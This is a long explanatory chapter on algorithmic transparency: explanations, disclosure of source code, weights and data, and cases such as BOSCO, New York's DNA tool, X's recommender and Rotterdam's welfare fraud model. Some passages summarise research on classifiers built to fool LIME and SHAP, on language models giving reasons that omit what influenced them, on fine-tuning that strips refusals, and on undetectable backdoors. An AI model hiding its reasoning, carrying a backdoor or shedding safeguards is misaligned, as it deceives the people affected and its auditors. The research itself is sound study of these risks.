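In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on real datasets and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they surveyed tended to settle such conflicts with rules of thumb, such as relying on a favourite method. There may be no better way in general, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for reasonably flexible models, methods like SHAP can do no better than guessing at some simple questions, including whether a small rise in an input would raise the score.

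Attribution can also make a biased model look unbiased. LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial people, who often have odd combinations of characteristics. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues used data on criminal defendants to build a classifier that exploited this. It decided purely by race when an input looked like a real person and switched to a harmless rule when the input looked artificial. The explanations mostly pointed to the harmless feature, and LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. A company would have to do this deliberately, and an inspector with the source code would probably find the switch, but someone who only received a letter explaining the decision would not.

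When a language model helps to make a decision, the reasons it gives may leave out something that influenced its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to pick A on the next question, and their plausible justifications hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those models are old now, but the difficulty remains. The stated reason is more output from the same model, so it can't show the person affected whether the model is misaligned.

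### What one person can find out

An explanation is best at exposing wrong data. In the earlier example of a branch form that recorded debt in single euros, the system treated an applicant who owed 10,000 euros as owing 10 million. The applicant is the person most likely to know her true debt, so she would spot the error immediately in a letter that gave "debt: 10 million euros" as the reason. The GDPR entitles her to see the data as well as the explanation, whereas an American letter that gives only "excessive obligations" as the reason might not reveal the error.

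An unfair rule is much harder to detect from one case. BEUC hopes that explanations will let consumers recognise discrimination and even discover that a system relied on biased data, but a single letter will rarely reveal either. "Your income was too low" could come from a fair model or from one that requires an income 20,000 euros higher in certain postcodes, and the recipient can't compare her case with another applicant's. Even if the lender told her that her address counted against her, she wouldn't know whom else the rule affected or whether people in her area default more often.

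The person affected also can't rule out that the explanation is a lie. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) compare the problem to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for a discriminatory reason and blames their shoes. They show that a service can always construct a false explanation that fits the individual decision. Exposing the lie takes at least two explanations that contradict each other, and these can be very hard to find by querying the system from outside.

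People who pool their cases can find patterns that none of them could see alone. In 2018 two German campaign groups, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation, asked the public to donate their Schufa credit reports, and journalists at Der Spiegel and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed more than 2,000 of them. They found people whom Schufa rated as an increased risk although their files contained nothing negative. But the donors were volunteers, so the journalists couldn't tell how common this was among the tens of millions of people Schufa scores.

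## Publishing source code

Programmers write source code, but computers usually run a version translated into machine instructions, which people can barely read. A company can therefore install software on a customer's computer without revealing the source. Source code is part of the system itself, whereas a list of criteria or a letter of reasons only describes the system, and the reader has to trust whoever wrote it.

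How much source code reveals depends on whether the rule was written by hand or learned from data. Hand-written rules are in the code, where a reader can compare them with the law, but a learned rule is in the weights, which the code usually just reads from a separate file. For the toy loan model, the code would reveal the inputs, their units and perhaps the threshold, but not the 0.8. With a chat model, nearly everything of interest is in the weights, and the same code can run a misaligned model or a well-behaved one.

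The boundary between source code and trained weights is less clear for small models, because engineers sometimes copy the weights into the program. In November 2023 the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published code that the national family benefits agency had used until 2018 to choose which households to investigate. The code contained the model's trained weights, so the group could calculate scores for typical households. It found that a low income, unemployment and an address in a deprived area all raised the score. The agency refused to release the version then in use.

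### Laws and bills

Few laws give everyone access to source code, and a French law of 2016 comes closest. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, by FSFE, a charity that campaigns for free software, explains that this law counts source code among the government documents that agencies must release in certain circumstances. French courts have nevertheless blocked access in some cases. In the Netherlands, an FSFE volunteer asked for the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates, and lost in court.

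New York City considered a much broader duty. *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy* (Katyal, 2019) describes a bill that council member James Vacca brought to a hearing in October 2017. It would have required every city agency that used algorithms to target services, penalties or policing to publish the source code. Agencies would also have had to let people submit data and see the results. For a learned model, this testing might have been more useful than the source code, since a tester can detect a rule based on postcode by changing the postcode.

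Nearly everyone at the hearing liked the aim, but critics warned that the bill was too broad and would expose city systems to attack. Others worried about the city's contracts with software companies. In December the council instead passed a law creating a task force to study the city's algorithms. The task force issued general recommendations in November 2019. The city never gave its members a full list of the systems in use. Since 2022, another local law has required agencies to report every year on their algorithmic tools, but not to publish the code.

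Katyal blames intellectual property law for much of the secrecy. Courts have repeatedly changed how far copyright and patents protect software, so a company is safest keeping its code a trade secret, whether the code runs a video game or helps a judge decide on bail.

A 2019 Idaho law covers pretrial risk assessment tools used in bail decisions, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. The public may inspect, audit and test "all documents, data, records, and information" that the builder used to build or validate the tool. Defendants may review the calculations and data behind their own scores, and builders can't use trade secrecy to block discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side obtains evidence from the other. The law doesn't mention source code by name, which is probably an advantage, because a duty to disclose whatever went into building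 a tool covers the training data and both hand-written and learned rules. An earlier draft would also have required builders to show that their tools were free of bias, but legislators removed that requirement.

Access to data matters a great deal for these tools. The news organisation ProPublica made the best-known criticism of one without having its code. Its journalists compared the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county with what those people did afterwards. As Katyal recounts, the formula wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at about twice the rate of white defendants. The tool's developer disputed the analysis, but they disagreed about which measure of fairness to use, which the source code would not have settled.

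US Representative Mark Takano introduced versions of a Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but none became law. The bills would have stopped developers from using trade secrecy to withhold forensic software from the defence in federal criminal cases. Defendants would have received the source code and a working copy of the version used in their case, along with earlier versions. A federal standards agency would have tested the software, and developers would have had to publish a description of their training data and their own test results.

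The working copy matters because large programs are hard to understand by reading alone. An expert who can run the program on chosen samples can check whether a suspicious line affects the results.

All these measures give code to the public or to defendants. Regulators have separate powers to demand it, and some trade agreements limit governments' power to require its disclosure.

### BOSCO

The most detailed court ruling on public access to source code comes from Spain and concerns BOSCO, an energy ministry program. BOSCO uses rules written by people to tell electricity companies whether a customer qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount for vulnerable households. Everyone already receiving the discount had to register again by the end of 2018, and BOSCO reassessed them.

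Far fewer people got the discount than the government had expected. FSFE puts the number at almost 1.5 million, down from 2.4 million under the previous scheme and out of an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), by Civio, the Madrid non-profit newsroom that brought the case, put it at 1.1 million out of 5.5 million. Civio attributed the shortfall to a complex application process and a lack of information about rejections as well as to faulty software, so these figures don't measure how often BOSCO was wrong. But some rejections did look like mistakes. For example, BOSCO automatically turned down a retired widow who qualified because of her status, even though her income was over the limit.

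In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of tests checking the program against that specification, the source code, and anything else that would show how the program worked. The ministry didn't answer. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered it to release the documentation and test results but not the code. According to El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, the council rejected the ministry's security arguments and withheld the code only because of intellectual property.

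Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* lists the documents that the ministry produced. They include a functional analysis, which sets out what a program should do in each situation, and use cases, which follow particular kinds of request through the system. Civio used these design documents, without any code, to show that BOSCO was denying the discount to people entitled to it, and reported the errors to the government.

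Readers can find some of a program's errors without its source code, because those errors are already in the specification. Suppose a specification tells the program to reject everyone above the income limit and only then to check who is a pensioner. Even if the programmer follows it exactly, the program will refuse pensioners whom the law exempts from the limit. A reader who knows the law can find this error in the specification, but can't tell from it whether the programmer followed it. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* explains that the newsroom still needed the code to verify that the rest of the application worked.

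Civio lost twice in the lower courts, in December 2021 and April 2024, and had to pay 3,500 euros in costs. Both courts relied on two technical reports. In one, a ministry IT official argued that outsiders with the code could mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers and reach the tax agency's data. In the other, an expert from the National Cryptologic Centre claimed that opening any source code creates vulnerabilities. Civio replied that the code shouldn't contain the passwords for those databases. By then the transparency council no longer opposed release. The government had also published the code of Radar Covid, its contact-tracing app, and called this an exercise in transparency.

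On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Civio. It gave weight to the fact that BOSCO decides automatically and without stating reasons. An error in the program has what the court called a "multiplier effect", because it can deny thousands of people their entitlement, whereas an official who misreads a form harms one applicant. The court also noted that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs worked properly.

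The court accepted that releasing code can create security risks, but found that agencies can generally foresee them and design the software accordingly. If the general claim that open code is vulnerable were enough to refuse disclosure, no one could ever obtain any program's code. According to Civio, the judges added that transparency might equally improve security, because agencies would take more care and outsiders could find weaknesses the agency had missed. They cited Radar Covid as an example. They also accepted that giving Civio the program would not reveal the applicants' personal data.

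The intellectual property argument failed because the ministry had never explained what harm disclosure would do. The court considered intellectual property protection weaker when the state owns the program and isn't selling it, so a company that licenses its software to an agency would have a better case than the ministry did. Under the ruling, an agency can still refuse to disclose source code if it shows a specific risk that outweighs the public interest.

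Civio reported that the ministry still hadn't given it the code at the end of 2025, and made getting it a goal for 2026. It is unclear whether the ministry has handed it over since. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes a grant to Civio for tracking which agencies defy the ruling, and mentions the order to release BOSCO's code but doesn't mention the ministry releasing it. Outsiders therefore found the known errors in BOSCO by reading its design documents, which the ministry had to release in 2019.

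Other Spanish authorities are also resisting disclosure. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that the regional government of Galicia won't release the model in an AI system that matches unemployed people with jobs. The government argues that publication would deprive it of its return on investment, and cites unspecified security problems. Civio has taken the case to the region's high court. The Supreme Court didn't have to consider a system whose rules are in its weights, because BOSCO's were in its code.

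El Derecho's *El [mal] uso de los algoritmos por la Administración tributaria* describes a national bill, published in June 2026, to reinforce the confidentiality of the algorithms that the tax agency uses against fraud. The bill lapsed when the government called a general election. The agency says it selects taxpayers for checks using human-defined rules, which it does not count as AI. The article argues that a human-designed risk model can be just as opaque and biased as a learned one.

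### The Forensic Statistical Tool

The clearest case of an implementation error revealed by source code comes from New York City's medical examiner, whose laboratory analyses DNA for criminal cases. Samples from a gun or a door handle often contain a mixture of several people's DNA. From 2011 the laboratory used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), to estimate how much more likely a mixture would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if a stranger had. The program made this comparison at up to fifteen places in the genome where DNA varies between people, and multiplied the results.

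The laboratory used FST in more than 1,300 cases, and for five years it successfully resisted requests from defence experts to examine the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to disclose the code confidentially to the defence in a gun case. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found an undocumented function that silently dropped a place from the calculation if the variants detected there made up at least 97% of those in the population.

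There is some logic to dropping a place where nearly all the common variants turn up, since almost anyone would match there and the match is weak evidence about most suspects. But such a place can help a suspect who carries a rare variant missing from the mixture. Suppose the results at fourteen places are together 200 times more likely if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if they did not, and the fifteenth, where the suspect's variant is absent, multiplies this ratio by 0.05. The correct result is 10, which is weak evidence, but a program that drops the fifteenth place reports 200.

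The laboratory had added the function in 2011, after a state commission approved the tool, and said the change was minor. In October 2017 Caproni lifted the confidentiality order at ProPublica's request, which let anyone test that claim. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, including Adams, tested it in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019) on samples from the laboratory's validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of 439 samples, or 24%. For people whose DNA was not in the sample, the function tended to shift the result towards indicating that it was.

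The function did what its programmer intended, but it was an implementation error in the sense that it made the program depart from the method that the laboratory had described and the state had approved. Reading the descriptions of FST's method would not have revealed the function, because they omitted it. Someone with black-box access might have noticed that some results didn't match the published formula, but would have had to guess why. With the code, Adams could find the function, and Matthews and colleagues could compare results with and without it.

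They also needed the laboratory's samples, because the code showed when FST would drop data but not how often this happened in practice or whom it harmed.

### X's recommender

The social media company X has published two quite different versions of the code for the recommender behind its main feed. The first came out on 31 March 2023, when the company was still Twitter. It covered the whole process of choosing posts, from collecting about 1,500 candidates for each user, to ranking them with a neural network of about 48 million weights, to filtering the results. The second, in January 2026, covered a redesigned system that relies on a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the company's Grok model.

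| Did the release include… | March 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| code for collecting, ranking and filtering posts? | Most of it | Most of it |
| the design of the ranking model? | Yes | Yes |
| the production model's weights? | No | No |
| the training data? | No | No |
| the points for each predicted action? | Yes, as of April 2023 | No |

The points assigned to each user action were the most informative part of the 2023 release. The neural network predicts how likely a user is to take various actions on a post, and the system multiplies each probability by that action's points and adds up the results. A like was worth 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the author then engaged with 75. A report to the moderators was worth −369. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. Counting only these actions, the score is 0.05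 + 0.135 − 0.037, or about 0.15. The reply adds nearly three times as much as the like despite being a tenth as likely, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a report takes away most of what the like adds.

Twitter gave these numbers in the accompanying documentation, not in the program. According to the documentation, the system read them from a separate settings file, and the company could change them at any time. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who analysed the release for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, considered the formula its most important revelation.

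Readers also found a setting that by default multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Another part of the code sorted authors into groups that included Democrats, Republicans and Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter said it used these labels only to measure how changes affected each group, and it deleted them from the code within hours.

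That explanation fitted the published code, but readers couldn't confirm that the code was complete or in use. Six weeks before the release, the newsletter Platformer had reported that engineers had boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. The published code contained no such multiplier. Twitter might have removed it, or kept it in a settings file or in unpublished code. The published code also soon became outdated, because the company barely changed it until September 2025.

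In the meantime, researchers studied the feed from outside. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found in 2024 that, from mid-July, views of Musk's posts had more than doubled relative to other prominent accounts. A change to the algorithm may have been the cause, but Musk also endorsed Donald Trump for president that week, which would have attracted attention by itself. Up-to-date code and settings might have helped researchers decide between these explanations.

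The code would have helped much less in measuring the feed's effect on its users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative views on several issues, such as the criminal investigations into Trump. A reader of the 2023 release would not have predicted this, because the ranking formula contains no political term. Any political lean would have come from the engagement predictions, which depend on weights that the company withheld.

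The 2026 code is shorter and easier to read, but it reveals less about the ranking. X said it had removed every hand-designed input and most of its hand-written rules, leaving the transformer to infer what users want from their past activity. Readers could see which actions the model predicts, including blocking or muting the author. They could also see that it scores each post independently of the other candidates, and that the system then lowers the scores of further posts by the same author. But X withheld the file that sets the points for each action, citing security, so readers couldn't tell whether a reply still counted for more than a like.

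In 2023, a reader could find the advantage for paying subscribers in the code because an engineer had written it as a multiplier. If the new model has learned to favour some group of authors, that preference is in its weights, and the published code would not show it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release gives an impression of transparency but outsiders can't use it to audit the system.

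## Publishing model weights

X withheld the weights of its ranking model, but other developers publish theirs. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models, for example, or of R1 from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

A weights file contains the numbers set during training, arranged in tables. The file for the toy loan model would contain 0.04, −0.06 and −0.8. A small chat model might have 7 billion weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a good laptop.

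The weights can't be used on their own. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, treats a model as the weights, the architecture and the inference code. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, such as which tables to multiply together, and the inference code carries it out. A chat model also needs its tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The recipient also has to know what the inputs mean. Someone who didn't know that the loan model takes income in thousands of euros would conclude that living in a flagged postcode has the same effect on an application as earning 20 euros less, when the true figure is 20,000.

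### What the holder of a file can do

When someone tests a chat model through its developer's website, the developer can log every question, limit how many the tester asks, and replace the model halfway through the study. The developer's terms of use may also prohibit some questions, as Rhodes and Singer found. A tester who has a copy of the weights can ask anything, as often as their computers allow. The developer doesn't learn what they asked, so it can't patch the model's answers to those questions.

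The holder can also record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers between input and output. Researchers commonly use them to build a probe. For example, a researcher can run the model on a few thousand true and false statements, save the activations from one stage of the calculation, and fit a simple formula that predicts from them which statements are true. If the formula also works on new statements, the researcher can look for cases where it predicts "false" but the model's output presents the statement as true, which a user of the service can't do because they see only the output.

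Fine-tuning helps testers find out what a model can do when it refuses a request. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a user can't tell whether it could give a correct explanation. A short round of extra training on compliant answers usually removes the refusals, so a tester can check. Someone who wants to poison people can do the same, which is a major objection to releasing the weights of very capable models.

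Results from a released file may not hold for the service of the same name, which adds its own prompts and filters.

### What the law requires and rewards

The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to publish weights. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a copy of the provision as amended by July 2026, lists what providers of general-purpose models must produce: documentation for regulators who ask for it, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. Laws on government software or records can require more, but they don't apply to a private company's chat model. Idaho's duty to disclose everything used to build a pretrial risk tool would seem to cover a weights file, and freedom of information laws may cover a file that a public body holds.

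The AI Act instead encourages voluntary publication by exempting providers from some duties. A provider need not prepare the documentation for regulators or the information for other companies if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information on the architecture and how to use the model. A provider based outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this category, so the largest open models don't benefit.

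The European Commission's guidelines (2025) set out the conditions. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits use to research or requires companies with many users to negotiate separately. Meta's Llama licences have included such a clause for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A model also doesn't qualify if it is available only on the provider's own website and visitors have to pay or look at advertisements. But a licence may prohibit specific uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

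The documentation that the exemption waives includes the provider's account of how it trained and tested the model, with the results. The Act's recitals justify the waiver by treating a model with public weights as already highly transparent, but a regulator with few engineers might learn more from a page of failed tests than from the weights themselves. The Commission accepts that an open release may reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory.

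### Whether weights without data count as open

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published its own Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It has no legal force, and it requires much more than the AI Act does.

| | AI Act exemption | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public |
| Code | Information on the architecture | All code used to train and run the system |
| Training data | The summary that providers owe anyway | Enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system |
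| Limits on use | Narrow safety limits allowed | None |

According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested the Open Source AI Definition found that a few models, such as OLMo and Pythia, met it. Most of these came from research groups. Llama 2, Grok and Mistral's Mixtral did not meet the definition.

Open-source software has to come in the "preferred form" for modifying it, which means source code rather than machine instructions, but people disagree about what that form is for a model. In the discussion under the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of data information*, one software developer wrote that retraining even Mistral 7B, a small model, was entirely beyond their budget, so they would start from the weights to modify it. The developer cared about the training data only when trying to understand the model.

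The OSI holds that weights alone don't make a model open source, a position it repeated in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), but it doesn't require developers to release all the training data. Such a requirement would exclude many models that were trained legally. A hospital that trains a model, for example, can't publish its patients' records. EU copyright law lets developers copy published works for training, unless the owner has objected, but doesn't let them republish those works as a dataset.

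Critics think this concedes too much. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objects that the public can't reproduce a system without its training set, and accuses the OSI of shaping the definition to suit existing models. Stoutner (2025), a developer of the Debian operating system, argues on its mailing list that Debian should put models without available training data in its section for non-free software. The Free Software Foundation also wants users to have the complete training inputs. It considers licences that list banned uses non-free and unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, so it would reject some licences that the Commission accepts.

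Someone looking for faults can find the postcode penalty in the toy model's weights, but needs the training data to tell whether the penalty came from loan officers' past refusals or from borrowers' missed payments.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

A case in Rotterdam shows separately what outsiders learned from a model's code, its weights and its data. From 2017 to 2021, the city used machine learning to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. In some investigations officials checked bank statements, and in others they visited people's homes and reportedly counted their toothbrushes. The consultancy Accenture helped build the first version, and the city took over development in 2018.

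Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries to find systems like this across Europe (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the city first released the code that trained the model, a list of its inputs with their relative importance, the city's performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. It released the model file later, in autumn 2022. The city shared that file when it faced possible court action, according to Pulitzer Center's copy of *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a story that Lighthouse published with WIRED.

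Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The journalists found the real records, without names or postcodes, in the code of the web page that displayed the charts. The city confirmed that it had included them by accident.

The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. It had 500 trees, each with up to nine questions about a person, such as whether their recorded gender was female. The answers in each tree led to a value, and the combined values gave a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked recipients by score and referred the top tenth for investigation. The 315 inputs included age, the length of the person's last relationship, and 54 subjective assessments by caseworkers.

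The first release showed that the model's inputs included language skills and caseworkers' impressions, and that age was by far the most important input. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. The code also included a test for whether certain groups were over-represented among the high scores, which the city said it had never run, though it had run similar checks. But the importance figures didn't show whether each input raised or lowered the score.

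The journalists ran the model on two copies of the records of the 12,707 people in its training data. The copies were identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag the women as high-risk.

Comparing the scores of real men and women would have understated this effect. The women in the records scored about 0.01 higher on average, but changing gender alone produced a gap of almost 0.02, because the men had other characteristics that raised their scores, or the women had some that lowered theirs. For parents, comparing real scores would have overstated the effect. Parents were over-represented among the high scores by a factor of 1.7, but changing every record to that of a parent with one child gave a factor of only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other characteristics common among parents.

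The model did not use ethnicity as an input, but about 20 of its inputs concerned language. When the journalists set people's Dutch to poor rather than strong, the model was about 2.2 times as likely to flag them. According to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, selecting people as high-risk based on language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin.

The effects of different traits also added up. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th on a list where everyone above 27,000 risked investigation. Changing his gender moved him up 4,542 places, and giving him two children added another 2,134. A recent break-up after a long relationship added 3,267 places, and trouble paying bills added 1,959. Together, these changes raised the rank to 28,717, above the threshold for investigation. The ranks are estimates, because Lighthouse simulated the full list from an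 average and a spread that the city supplied.

All these results came from running the model rather than reading its trees, so black-box access would have been enough if the city had allowed unlimited queries. The gender test alone took 25,414 queries. With the file, the journalists could run every test without asking the city for permission each time.

The accidentally released data exposed a fault that neither the code nor the model file would have shown. The training records included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model's harsh treatment of the young rested on very few cases. About half of the people in the data had a "0" for native language, and the city didn't know what the 0 meant. The model gave these people high scores more often than it gave them to others. This could be an implementation error, but it's hard to be sure without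 knowing how the zeros got there.

The journalists never got the outcomes of the investigations, so they couldn't test whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, or whether the groups it flagged broke the rules more often. If some groups did, even an accurate model would have given them higher scores. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. The city retrained the model every year, so the results apply only to the version in use in 2020 and 2021.

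Outsiders rarely get this much access. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers (2023) contrasts Rotterdam with Michigan, whose MiDAS system wrongly denied unemployment benefits to tens of thousands of people. Ten years after its launch, a lawyer who represented claimants still didn't know whether he had seen "the formal algorithm".

### What a file can hide

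Anyone can follow a single tree in the Rotterdam model, but the score depends on all 500 trees, which together contain up to 4,500 questions. Because the answer to one question determines which questions come next, being male can raise one person's score and lower another's. No single amount describes its effect on everyone. A chat model's weights are even harder to follow because they contain no questions.

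Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in a model do, and they can fully explain some tiny models. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small network that had learned a form of addition in which totals wrap around, as hours do on a clock. They found that the network converted the numbers it was adding into rotations around a circle and combined the rotations.

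Researchers have recovered fragments of the algorithms that large models use. In 2025 a team at Anthropic used a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku to trace how it answered particular prompts. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit. Asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one. Researchers with access to the weights can therefore detect false explanations that they couldn't detect from the model's words alone. But the team got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and each account covered a single prompt. Someone looking for misalignment still has to guess which prompts and internal signals to examine, and failing to find misalignment doesn't prove that the model is aligned.

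A malicious trainer can make the search harder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors in classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the result by altering the input slightly. A contractor who trained a lender's model could sell the key to applicants who expected a refusal.

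"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results. The first is that any classifier can be backdoored so that a tester with only black-box access can't feasibly find even one input on which the honest and backdoored versions differ. This assumes that secure digital signatures are possible, which most computer scientists believe. Someone with the weights might still notice that something was wrong.

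The second result covers testers who have all the weights and the training data. They have no efficient way to determine whether the model has a backdoor, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers think. But the proof applies only to some simple types of network. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (2023) described extending it to modern networks, which have many more layers, as the big open question. Both results concern deliberately planted faults, so they don't imply that misalignment that arose by accident in training would be equally well hidden.

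The limit to simple networks may no longer hold, judging by the subtitle of *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), "Extending Cryptographic Undetectability to Modern Neural Networks". However, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. One of their methods cleans the whole model, but only works if the correct answers follow a certain kind of mathematical pattern. Others are more efficient but protect only the inputs the defender cares about, which might be enough for a lender with a few thousand applications to decide.

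## Describing or releasing the training data

A lender could summarize its loan model's training data in one line, such as "about 50,000 past applications from our own branches". It could also list the sources, naming the branches, the years and any credit agency that supplied records. It could provide a searchable index, so that a former applicant could enter a file number and learn whether the lender had trained on that application. Or it could release the data itself, a file of about 50,000 rows.

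*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures in much the same way. It found no policy that requires developers to answer queries about individual items. The main laws on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) require a summary that names some sources.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, even for free, to post documentation of its training data on their website. It covers systems released since January 2022 and also applies to companies that fine-tune or substantially modify a model (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, 2026). The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate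 aircraft in the national airspace, and defence or national security systems available only to a federal body. It remains in force while xAI, the developer of the Grok models, challenges it in court.

California Civil Code section 3111 requires a "high-level summary of the datasets" that covers twelve topics. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* addresses them in fewer than 300 words.

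| Topic in the statute | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers; no names |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Some "may be" under copyright |
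| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Some comes through partnerships |
| Whether it includes personal information | Some "may" |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | Some "may" |
| Any cleaning or processing, and why | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| When the developer collected the data | From about 2018, and still collecting |
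| When the developer first used it | 2021 |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI discloses that it trains on material from its users, who can opt out, and on synthetic data generated by other software. Its statement covers every system it offers in California, so a reader can't tell which data trained which model. Developers must state whether their datasets include copyrighted material or personal information, but OpenAI says only that they "may", which is compatible with both answers. The dates are also puzzling, because OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and so must have used some datasets before 2021. Perhaps it counted only the systems that the law covers.

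It isn't clear whether a single collective summary complies with the law. The bill originally required a description of each dataset, but legislators weakened the wording after companies objected that it would expose trade secrets. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup still considers such a summary arguably contrary to the law's purpose and text. Some developers followed the statute more closely. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) organizes its answers under numbered headings, and Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's.

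xAI's California disclosure also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). An illustrator who had posted drawings online could infer that Grok might have trained on them, which she probably suspected already. The vagueness may be deliberate, since xAI's own complaint questioned whether a developer could comply by giving "the Internet" as a source, as PPC Land reported.

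### The European template

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train them. Providers must use the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but how much a provider must reveal depends on where the data came from.

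| Kind of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
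| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |

Providers also report the total size of each kind of data, in one of three broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Providers don't have to reveal how much of the training came from each source.

A small website will rarely be in the top 10%, so the Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. These answers would serve as a rudimentary index, but providers are not required to give them.

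The duty to publish a summary of training content began on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries and one similar document. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The paper scored each of the five documents on up to 242 points. The Swiss model Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Microsoft's Phi-4 did worst, with 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

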